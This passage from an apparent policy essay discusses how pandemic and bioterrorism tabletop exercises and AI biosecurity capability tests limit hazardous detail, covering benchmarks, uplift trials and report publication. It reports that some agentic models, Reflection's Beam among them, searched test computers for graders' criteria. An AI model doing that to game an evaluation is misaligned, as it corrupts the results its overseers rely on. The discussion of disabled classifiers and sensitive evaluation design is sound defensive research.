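In the final move, the players acted as an international commission of inquiry and assessed several ways to prevent misuse. They were most optimistic about managed access, in which developers check who wants to use a powerful tool and why. Most of them wanted to reject controls on training data or explore them only in very limited contexts. The players also wanted measures to target the most critical steps in developing a weapon. But managed access would have stopped the attackers in the scenario only if they needed the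 tool, and the published scenario doesn't show whether they did.

The choice of attacker creates a similar difficulty. Players compared the group with Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which they thought had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities intercepted them. They worried that AI could supply the missing expertise to future groups. The fictional group already had its own scientists, so its success is a poor illustration of that worry. (The players broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently do what it did.)

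### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants in all, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, Viral Uplift, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a global pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

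The exercises belong to a series about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. According to RAND's report on another scenario in the series, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants assess what the crisis means for US security, discuss options their staffs present, and recommend a response to the president.

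The Viral Uplift participants rated better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Their other recommendations depended on a few questions on which they disagreed. Some were about policy, such as whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and when to threaten or retaliate against another country. They also disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", which is closer to a question of fact.

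Running one scenario ten times made this pattern easier to see. If the briefing had specified exactly what the AI model contributed, participants would have had less to disagree about, and RAND might have missed how much their advice depended on the model's role. But the exercises can't show who was right. Girven, a co-author of the report, describes the aim of the wider series as "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what this method can deliver.

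RAND's public summary describes the virus only as AI-generated and does not explain how the organisers handled hazardous detail. Starting with an accident lets the organisers begin the crisis without writing a plan of attack, though that may not be why RAND chose it.

### Ways to limit the detail

These exercises suggest four techniques, although their organisers rarely present them as ways of handling information hazards.

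- Organisers can invent the sensitive elements. Clade X had an invented virus, and NTI has used invented countries. The same idea works for AI models. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing. Nobody had to identify a weakness in a real product.
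- They can give results without the route to them. "The group used design tools" is a result, and so is a case count. The players can act on both.
- They can ask an outsider to review the draft. The planning guide *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions* tells organisers to go through their documents at least three months beforehand, which leaves time for this. The outside help on record is mostly about quality. Deloitte staff built NTI's epidemiological model, for example, and RAND puts its research reports through peer review for quality and objectivity. A reviewer looking for hazards would have to ask something else, namely what an attacker could learn from the draft.
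- They can keep technical material separate from what everyone sees. In Dark Winter, individual players received memos on matters within their own roles. The organisers did this for realism, but the same arrangement would let a scientific adviser read a restricted annex and give the other players only her conclusion.

If only one player reads the annex, the others can't question her interpretation of it, and the organisers have to protect a hazardous document. This technique makes sense only when the decision depends on the restricted detail.

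### What a vague scenario can hide

Several things must go right for an attack to succeed, and players in a scenario usually learn only that they all did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack has five steps and a group has an independent 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If an AI tool raises the chance at one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to just under 6%. That is a big relative increase, but the group still fails about 94% of the time, and the best place to stop it may be one of the other four steps. Players who see only the resulting pandemic can't tell this case from one in which the tool makes success almost certain.

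Some players in the NTI exercise said a real attack might fail because the attackers lacked physical access to materials and equipment, or the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. They said AI might not remove these obstacles. The fictional group had already overcome both before the first move.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Officials need to know how unlikely the attack was when deciding whether to restrict AI models, monitor laboratory suppliers or spend the money on surveillance, because the answer determines which of these would reduce the risk most. They don't need to know it to choose who gets the vaccine first once an outbreak has started. Vagueness therefore did less damage in Dark Winter than it could do in the last move of the NTI exercise or in Viral Uplift.

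Dark Winter still managed to combine vagueness with an unnecessary claim. A briefing slide on possible origins told players that an attacker who had the virus would face no major technical problems in growing and spreading it. None of the four decisions in the opening memo depended on that, and the slide gave the players no way to check it. It is also the kind of remark about ease that caught Zawahiri's attention. (The exercise took place two years after his message, so it wasn't the warning he had in mind.)

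Leitenberg criticised a similar assumption in Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise about smallpox attacks on European and North American cities. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he called its assumptions about how easily terrorists could create and disperse the agent "grossly misleading". *Navigating the Storm*, the organisers' report, lists increasing political and scientific interest in international biosecurity as one purpose of the exercise. That aim gave the organisers an incentive to choose an attack that works, which is a good reason for someone else to check their assumptions, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

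Players do not necessarily believe that a scenario is likely. Several of NTI's players described theirs as an event that security professionals take seriously despite its assumed low probability. The group as a whole still called it plausible, and O'Prey and Teran made that their first finding. The finding is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is because the players, though they included real experts, were reacting to a story in which the attack had already succeeded.

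Organisers could reduce the problem without describing a method of attack. They could tell players which broad kinds of obstacle the attackers had overcome, such as a lack of money, materials or skill, and give a range of expert estimates of how often a similar group would fail. They could also run a second version in which the attack fails or the police intervene early, and see whether the players still recommend the same policies. If the recommendations change, they depended on an assumption about how likely the attack was to succeed, which the exercise did not test. Evidence for that assumption has to come from other sources, such as uplift studies or tests that use harmless substitute tasks.

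## What is recorded and released after a government exercise

An exercise can leave a sensitive record even if organisers keep every detail of an attack out of the scenario, because players spend hours describing what their organisations could and couldn't do in a crisis, often more frankly than they would in public. What happens to those remarks depends on who writes them down, who approves the report and who receives it.

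### From the notes to the final report

American organisers can follow the procedure in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), FEMA's doctrine for exercises on any kind of emergency. The planning team specifies the expertise and, where necessary, the security clearance that record keepers need. A lead evaluator then oversees their recruitment and training. Evaluators judge how well the players perform. Note takers write down what people say in group discussions, in interviews and in the "hotwash", the debriefing that follows play. Both keep their notes so that the evaluation team can use them for the report. Observers and safety staff can also contribute information, and players may take their own notes, so organisers who want to control the record need a rule that covers everyone in the room.

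Under the doctrine, evaluators are meant to work in a "non-attribution environment", which normally means that the record doesn't link a remark to the person who made it. An official is more likely to admit that her department has no plan for something if her name won't appear beside the admission. But evaluators also have to reconstruct events, so they try to establish who made each decision, when and how. They can usually do this by recording a role or an organisation instead of a name. People may still be identifiable, because organisers keep the sign-in sheets and a small exercise may have only one person from each agency.

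Non-attribution also doesn't make the information itself safer. If a hospital manager explains which of her backup systems doesn't work, an attacker can use that just as well without knowing who said it. It also means honest readers can't tell whether a worrying technical claim came from a virologist or a press officer.

Organisers mark the documents in two ways. One marking identifies them as exercise material, so that nobody mistakes an invented outbreak for a real one. The other shows how sensitive they are, for example "For Official Use Only" or "secret". The doctrine also suggests who should receive each document. In exercises where people act out the response, players get a plan that leaves out the scenario, and only the staff running and evaluating the exercise get the timed list of events. Yet all participants may receive the "ground truth", a document with the detailed facts of the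 scenario. Sharing it is harmless in a hurricane exercise, but the organisers of an exercise about a deliberate attack should probably restrict it.

Journalists learn much less. The press release leaves out anything that would spoil the exercise if a player read it beforehand. Reporters invited to a tabletop by the sponsor should be out of the room when players discuss anything potentially sensitive. The doctrine also advises against filming because it may inhibit the discussion.

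After the exercise, the evaluation team drafts the after-action report and gives it to the exercise director, who sends it to the participating organisations. Their senior leaders, or people they nominate, review and confirm the findings. Participants then meet to agree on the strengths, the weaknesses, and who will fix what by when. The final version goes to planners, participants and other "preparedness stakeholders, as appropriate". These steps don't include publication, so the public will see the report only if the sponsor decides to publish it.

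This procedure is good for catching factual errors and getting agencies to accept responsibility for repairs. It is less likely to produce a candid public account, because the organisations that confirm the findings are also the ones criticised in them. It is also not a check for hazards, since an agency may object to an embarrassing paragraph that would not help an attacker and approve a dull one that would.

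The standard template, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a space on every page for a protective marking. It allows two or three sentences for the scenario, and most of the rest covers performance. Evaluators rate each capability on a four-point scale, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed", and explain the cause of each weakness. They then list corrective actions, with a responsible organisation and a completion date for each. A report that follows the template will therefore contain far more about the defenders' weaknesses than about the attack.

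Think tanks can often publish more freely. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which China exploited American unrest over AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Dedicated note takers used a standard template, and the researchers combined the findings from all seven games in a public after-action report, which makes it harder to trace a remark to one player or session. RAND funded the work itself, and its players included former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. They could probably have revealed fewer current weaknesses than serving officials could.

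### The Traffic Light Protocol and CISA's AI exercise

When companies and governments take part in the same exercise, they need markings that both understand. In cybersecurity they often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Whoever provides a piece of information chooses its label, which tells recipients how widely they may share it.

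| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels depend on trust. A recipient who wants to share something more widely has to ask the source, who can change the label. The labels are not a legal classification, don't set rules for storing files, and don't override freedom-of-information laws.

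In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads US civilian cyber defence, used the AMBER label for an exercise about AI. It was the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. As CISA announced the next day, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, responding to an invented incident involving a system that uses AI. The announcement named many of the participants, among them Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, the FBI and the National Security Agency, but didn't describe the incident. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, that is standard practice for tabletop exercises. (It isn't universal. Anyone could watch Clade X on Facebook.)

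Under AMBER, an OpenAI employee could brief colleagues and clients who needed the information, but couldn't give it to a reporter. Two people involved did speak to Axios, but in general terms that would be of little use to an attacker. Clayton Romans of CISA said the incident explored "threats we are seeing now", and Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the group had considered how attackers might use AI in future.

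CISA later released the scenario as a download on its web page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which also describes the goals of that exercise and a second one. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for responding to AI security incidents. CISA has since published the finished playbook, which gives companies guidance on voluntarily sharing information about incidents.

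The page doesn't describe how the participants performed, which may have been more sensitive than the scenario. The incident was invented, but the companies were describing how they would respond with their real systems and staff. CISA could turn what it learned into general advice without exposing any one company. However, outsiders can judge only whether the first scenario was realistic, not whether the playbook's advice follows from what happened in the exercises.

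### The British commitment to publish

Restricting a report can also keep it from people who need to act on it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined what officials had done with the lessons of earlier exercises. Its first report, *Module 1* (2024), includes a section headed "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from experience. According to a summary on the Inquiry's website, the chair, Baroness Hallett, identified a failure to learn fully from past exercises as one flaw in British preparedness.

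Secrecy can explain only part of such a failure, because officials who have read an unpublished report can still act on it. Publishing the report lets hospitals, local councils and members of parliament ask whether officials have acted on it.

*Inquiry Recommendations*, from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, calls for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that specifies who will do what. They should keep these reports and plans in a single online archive open to everyone involved in emergency preparedness. The only exception to these steps is for reasons of national security. Because fewer people would read the archive than the published reports, it could hold operational detail that the public versions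 leave out.

In January 2025, the UK government (2025) presented Parliament with its formal response to the first Covid Inquiry report. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the government aims to publish findings from all Tier 1 exercises, the top national tier, within three months, but said that evaluating and reviewing such an exercise may take up to 12 months.

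If Civil Service World's paraphrase is accurate, the government narrowed the recommendation in two other ways. The Inquiry asked for reports on all civil emergency exercises, whatever their tier. It allowed an exception only for national security, whereas the government would withhold findings for any "justifiable reasons", with national security as an example. Under that wording, the government could withhold a report because it is embarrassing. In a later recommendation, on publishing scientific advice during an emergency, the Inquiry gave commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal privilege as examples of good reasons to withhold. That list is open-ended too, but a similar one for exercises would at least make weak excuses easier to challenge.

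Neither version makes clear whether the exception covers a whole report or only its sensitive passages. If one page about a poorly guarded laboratory is enough to hold back a hundred pages about care homes and schools, people lose a lot of useful information for a small gain in security.

Exercise Pegasus, in 2025, gave the government an early chance to apply the policy. A ministerial statement that September, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), described it as the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. Every government department was to take part, along with the devolved governments and representatives of local emergency forums. The emergence, containment and mitigation phases of the outbreak would take place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, and a recovery phase would follow in 2026.

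Another statement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), followed on 4 November, five days after the third session. It described the disease as a novel enterovirus from a fictional island and explained that enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The government also promised in the statement to publish the findings.

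In January 2026 Baroness Anderson, a government whip, told the House of Lords that interim findings had gone into a draft pandemic strategy, that the recovery phase would take place in the summer, and that the post-exercise report would come out in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government published the strategy in March. Its accompanying announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, described the strategy as directly informed by early findings from Pegasus. The *Pandemic preparedness strategy* itself gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report.

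Whether a December report is late depends on when the exercise ended. If it ended on 30 October 2025, the Inquiry's three-month deadline passed in January 2026, and the government's 12-month limit will pass before winter. If it ended with the recovery phase in the summer of 2026, the report would be close to the Inquiry's deadline and well within the government's limit. The government can reasonably argue that later phases affect how it interprets earlier ones. Still, the public will have waited more than a year for a full account of the lessons from September 2025, and a short report after each phase would have avoided most of that delay.

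### When publicity causes trouble

Publishing an exercise can lead to false claims about its organisers, even when the material is useless to an attacker. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a public tabletop exercise in which a fictional coronavirus killed 65 million people. Within months a real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, and people online presented the exercise as proof that the organisers had predicted or planned the pandemic. The Johns Hopkins center replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction. It had described the scenario as fictional at the time, and the figures it used to model the virus were not similar to those for the real one.

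NTI had the same problem with an exercise it ran with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. The scenario involved an engineered strain of monkeypox, and the published version dated the attack to May 2022. That month, health authorities began reporting a real international outbreak of monkeypox, now called mpox. NTI replied that the timing was a coincidence and that it had no reason to believe anyone had engineered the real virus. It also didn't expect the real outbreak to spread as fast as the fictional one or to kill as large a share of patients.

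Coincidences like these are less surprising than they look, because organisers choose diseases that experts worry about. Suppose experts consider ten families of virus the most likely sources of the next outbreak, and organisers hold 20 exercises over a decade, each on one of the ten chosen at random. If a real outbreak then comes from one of those families, the chance that at least one exercise featured that family is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A match in the same month is much rarer, but people circulate only the exercises that matched an outbreak.

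Keeping the exercises secret probably wouldn't have helped. A leaked document about a secret coronavirus exercise would have looked more suspicious than a public event, and the organisers would have had no public record to cite in their defence. Easier ways to reduce the risk of accusations include numbering the days in a scenario instead of using calendar dates, and explaining in advance why the organisers chose the disease. Inventing a virus isn't enough, since Event 201 did that and still drew accusations. Pegasus and the 2025 Munich exercise both featured an enterovirus, so a serious enterovirus outbreak in the next few years would probably lead to similar accusations.

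### Which findings can be published

Governments can usually publish failures in the response, such as a late warning or confusion over who makes a decision. They have more reason to withhold information about exploitable gaps or how to carry out an attack.

HSEEP's example of a well-written objective is for the staff of a fictional Central City to issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. Suppose they take 50 minutes because nobody knows who can approve the message. The city can and probably should publish all of that. If the delay came from a fault that an outsider could trigger, the city can still publish the 50 minutes but should withhold the cause until it has fixed the fault. The improvement plan already gives a completion date for each repair, and the city could reconsider the restriction on that date.

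Some findings belong in both categories. A vaccine shortage, for example, is a failure of preparation that taxpayers have good reason to know about, but someone planning an attack could use the information to choose a disease for which the country has no stock. That risk doesn't arise in a natural pandemic, so the same finding may be safe to publish after an exercise about a natural outbreak and more sensitive after one about terrorism.

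Even then, secrecy is a poor long-term defence. If a shortage lasts for years, suppliers, pharmacists and former officials will know about it, and secrecy will only hide it from the voters who might press the government to end it. Restricting release is much easier to justify when someone is already fixing the problem.

Attack detail can get into the record even if the scenario contains none, because expert players improvise. They may start to discuss how someone could have made the virus, as players did in the 2025 Munich exercise. One option is for the note taker to record only that the subject came up and what the players decided as a result. This avoids having to find and remove the detail later, but it also means nobody can check the experts' reasoning.

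## How capability tests are built to limit hazardous content

People who test an AI model often can't leave out hazardous technical detail, because the technical answer is what they want to assess. The model may write the dangerous answer, and the grader needs a correct answer to mark it against. Most tabletop exercises avoid both hazards, because the exercise still works if the note taker leaves out a discussion of how someone could have made the virus in the scenario.

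Evaluators sometimes increase the first hazard on purpose. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can better estimate a model's upper limits by using a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, and by turning the classifiers off. Such a test can produce text that ordinary users would struggle to get. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with an attack.

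The answer key is hazardous even if the model fails the test, and some models now search for it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which AI models worked as agents, which could run programs and search a computer's files. Several, including Reflection's own model, Beam, looked for files that might contain the graders' criteria or other information about the test. They found nothing that helped them, but a key stored where they could read it could have ruined the test and put hazardous answers into the transcript.

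### Choosing safer tasks

Many evaluators replace the dangerous task with a proxy, a harmless task that needs the same skills. For example, they can test whether a model could help someone fix a failed experiment on a dangerous virus by asking it about a similar failure with a harmless virus. If the skills are the same, the proxy is nearly as informative as the dangerous task, and the transcript is no more hazardous than a laboratory manual.

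*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, used proxies to test knowledge. Its questions covered things an attacker would have to learn first, topics close to the dangerous ones, and single components of what an attacker would need. The format also kept the models' output harmless. Each question had four possible answers, and the researchers checked which of the letters A to D the model rated most likely, so the model never had to write a sentence. However, anyone who has both the questions and the answer key still has the facts.

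A test of refusals doesn't need an answer key. *BioTIER* (2026) is a set of biology requests, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. When Reflection ran 542 of them, a panel of three AI models judged only whether each response addressed the request, so a wrong answer counted the same as a right one. Developers can base release decisions on results like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, under which a model can be deployed only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry requests. But the requests may be sensitive, and the results don't measure the model's knowledge.

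Evaluators can use harmless materials in physical tests. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, used a simulator to test whether models could write instructions for a laboratory robot. To check whether the instructions worked in practice, they ran some such instructions on a real robot with a commercial kit of harmless DNA. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, succeeded in all three experiments after a human showed it the error messages. It had done worse in the simulator, where the researchers suspect it didn't always check its work. The test with harmless DNA therefore showed that the model could do more than its simulator results had indicated.

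Evaluators can also ask about one step of a harmful process at a time. This gives away less than a request for a full plan. Liu and colleagues recommend minimising information hazards, but they also recommend that the tasks in a benchmark together represent the steps of a pathway to harm. These two aims conflict. The more completely a set of isolated questions covers the pathway, the closer the whole set comes to the plan that the evaluators were trying not to write. (The three tasks in ABC-Bench leave some steps out.)

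### A laboratory trial with harmless materials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study conducted in a physical laboratory. The study ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the models' safety classifiers were off.

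Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

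So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success. Another sign of a small benefit is that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

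The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about current models, which may help more.

The researchers kept the work safe mainly through their choice of materials. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and the virus were types that don't cause disease. The five tasks were also biologically unconnected, so together they didn't amount to anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and participants had safety training beforehand. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies with models in the trial, so the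 board was not fully independent of the industry.

The harmless version left out several things that a real attacker would have to do. Participants picked materials from an inventory instead of obtaining them, and worked in a laboratory that was already equipped. The researchers also simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. The 5.2% is therefore the share of people who completed three separate tasks, and does not measure how many could have made a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

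### Two question sets

Evaluators can remove the most sensitive questions from a test, restrict who receives it, or do both. WMDP and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test illustrate these choices. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) lists both among the three publicly described benchmarks that AI developers reported most often.

Li and colleagues wanted a public question set because private tests had made it hard for outside researchers to work on reducing the risks. They wrote 4,157 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, at a cost of more than $200,000. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the set against US export controls.

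The team removed 122 biology questions in this way but kept them for a private comparison. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. The comparison supports using the public questions as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, though it covers only two fairly small models and one format.

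It also suggests that withholding those questions protected less than it might seem. If models in 2024 could answer the withheld questions about as well as the public ones, much of the information was probably already available. The team mainly kept private the experts' judgement about which facts were sensitive.

SecureBio's virology test is more restrictive. Virologists wrote the questions about practical laboratory problems, and many include images. According to Reflection, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio has described the test publicly but restricts access to the questions. The table compares the two tests and includes recent virology scores from Reflection, which ran the test on 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The current size of WMDP comes from *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

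| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2024 | 2025 |
| Subject | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Practical laboratory problems in virology |
| Size | 4,157 questions in the original paper; about 3,670 in current use | 279 questions in the July 2026 version, of which 107 are text only |
| Handling of hazards | Experts removed sensitive questions and the team published the rest | No explicitly hazardous material, and restricted distribution |
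| Format | Choose one of four answers | Choose every correct statement from a list of four to ten |
| Current models | Largely saturated by June 2025 | Best open-weight model 56.4% on the text-only questions; human experts 21.1% |

WMDP is saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the test is of little use for comparing new ones. Researchers still use it to test unlearning.

The scores on the virology test are more striking than they look. Someone who guesses on WMDP will get about 25%. On the virology test, a model gets no credit unless it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Even with only four statements there are 16 possible selections, so a guesser would be right about 6% of the time, and far less often with ten. The best open-weight model scored more than twice as high as the experts. (Reflection didn't test closed models, so this isn't necessarily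 the highest score so far.)

Ho and Berg think the virology test is substantially more informative about real risk because it focuses on practical know-how that is hard to find online. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. The tests differ partly because Li and colleagues built WMDP largely for unlearning research. Restricting a test also helps keep its scores meaningful, since public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill.

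Newer benchmarks combine the two approaches. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations. The release plan for *BioDisclose* (2026) makes more of the method public, including descriptions of its 24 core scenarios, the scoring rules, the analysis code and the overall results, with placeholders for sensitive names, quantities and procedures. Outsiders can check how the scoring works and whether the totals follow from it, but not whether the original questions were good, which specialists would most want to know.

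### Participants, graders and transcripts

Evaluators usually check whether participants suit the study rather than whether they can be trusted. Hong and colleagues admitted adults who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and were willing to follow the safety rules. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists as a human comparison group, and checked their CVs and whether they had used AI to do the work. Such checks may be enough when the materials are harmless and the procedures are well known, but participants keep any skills they learn. Many students learn to grow cells at university, so the trial probably added little risk, but a study that taught a rarer skill would add more.

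A planning study about a real pathogen needs more caution. Reflection commissioned a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education each spent five hours planning how to make a dangerous virus, half with Beam and half with a rival model, Kimi K3. In its account, Reflection describes the participants' education but doesn't mention a security check. It could reasonably argue that novices with no laboratory would be unable to use what they learned, but that wouldn't apply to trained biologists, or to the experts who wrote the marking scheme and graded the plans.

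Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use with outside auditors, including personnel screening, non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and records of who opened which files. They also recommend "least privilege", which means giving people only the information their role requires. Their recommendations are for evaluators who visit AI companies, but the same rules would suit graders. For example, one expert could mark the first part of every answer and another the second, so that neither needed the full answer key. BioTIER's developers note that there is also little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access to more from the models than the public gets.

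Evaluators can also automate grading so that fewer people see hazardous answers. Liu and colleagues prefer programs that check whether an answer meets stated criteria, mainly because the results are easier to reproduce. Such a program can sometimes recognise a correct answer without anyone having to store one. Reflection used a jury of three AI models for answers that a simple program couldn't mark. An evaluator can run these models on its own computers, which avoids sending the answer key to another company. But AI graders make mistakes, so an expert still has to check a sample.

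Evaluators should decide which transcripts to keep before the test begins, because they can't recover deleted ones if someone disputes the result. Hong and colleagues recorded chat logs and search histories throughout their trial, under participant codes instead of names, and used the logs to help explain the results. On one task, the models often gave wrong technical details, and novices had trouble getting correct ones. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. With only the final scores, the researchers couldn't have told whether participants had ignored the models or had received poor help from them. They made their analysis plans and code public but don't list the chat logs among the available materials.

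A team that tests more dangerous content could keep the scores and the graders' comments, and delete the raw answers once a second expert has checked the grading. This would leave less for a thief to steal, but nobody could regrade the answers if the answer key turned out to be wrong. A compromise is to keep a random sample under tight security for a fixed period. The choice is much easier with a good proxy task, because most of the transcripts are harmless.

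### What a safer test can miss

A proxy is useful only if people or models that do well on it would also do well on the real task. Liu and colleagues found that models performed very well on tasks with published procedures and less well on one that required an original solution. A harmless proxy usually has plenty of published material behind it, so if the harmful task doesn't, a model's score on the proxy may exaggerate how much it could help with the harmful task. A proxy can also make a model look less capable than it is if the model refuses to attempt it. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused the most sensitive task in ABC-Bench every time, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose.

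Removing hazardous items from a marking scheme has a similar drawback. The experts who wrote the scheme for Reflection's planning trial left out several key requirements so that the document wouldn't become an information hazard. A plan could therefore get full marks and still lack something essential. This didn't affect the outcome much, since 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The low scores fit that conclusion, but the trial couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

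Isolated questions also don't measure how hard it is to complete all the steps in sequence. Suppose a process has ten steps and someone with an AI model has an independent 80% chance of completing each. They would complete the whole process only about 11% of the time. If the chance at each step rose to 95%, they would complete it about 60% of the time, but the improvement would look modest on ten separate tests. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which would raise both completion rates, but they have to notice that it failed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than two-thirds of the AI group grew cells, but only about one in 20 completed the core sequence.

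Evaluators have some good replies to these objections. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. They don't claim that a high score shows that a model is dangerous, because a model may have the knowledge but be unable to combine it. Ho and Berg interpret such benchmarks similarly. On this view, evaluators can use proxies to clear weak models cheaply and reserve expensive studies for the rest. However, many current models score too high to be cleared this way.

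Another reply is to make proxies more realistic without making them more dangerous. Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions of their benchmark could cover more steps. Hong and colleagues measured progress through each task as well as final success, which revealed differences that the main result missed. They also chose models partly for their virology test scores, so the trial was a rough check on what those scores mean in practice. The gap between the two results suggests answering an expert's question is easier than helping a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

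Even realistic trials can give misleading results. Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory study may overstate the danger if the proxy is too easy or the laboratory is fully equipped. It may understate the danger if it is much shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less determined than a real attacker.

### When the real task needs a government laboratory

Private evaluators can learn a great deal from harmless materials, and most of them should use nothing else. A government laboratory may need to test the real task in two situations. The first is when the correct answer is itself classified, as it may be for nuclear weapons. Outside experts can't legally write the answer key or grade responses against it, so people with security clearances have to run the test.

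Suppose that novices with an AI model reliably succeed with a harmless virus, but experts disagree about whether a dangerous one would be much harder to work with. More proxy tests won't settle that, but a laboratory with suitable containment, legal authority and experienced staff might be able to. It wouldn't have to let novices make anything. The laboratory's scientists could compare the model's advice with existing classified records, or test one disputed step themselves. Pannu and colleagues recommend similar precautions for experiments that AI systems run on their own, including a review beforehand and a secure setting.

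Such tests have serious drawbacks. An accident could cause the outbreak the work was meant to prevent, other countries might mistake it for weapons research, and outsiders would have to accept the result largely on trust. A government can reduce the first two risks by using the laboratory to validate harmless proxy tests instead of testing every new model. If cleared scientists find that scores on a harmless test closely track scores on the real one, they can say so publicly, and everyone else can keep using the harmless test. That would extend the comparison Li and colleagues made with their 122 private questions.

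A real test is also unnecessary if the result wouldn't change the decision. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, but they didn't think the existing tests provided strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make these weapons.

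## How an organisation decides whether to release a finding

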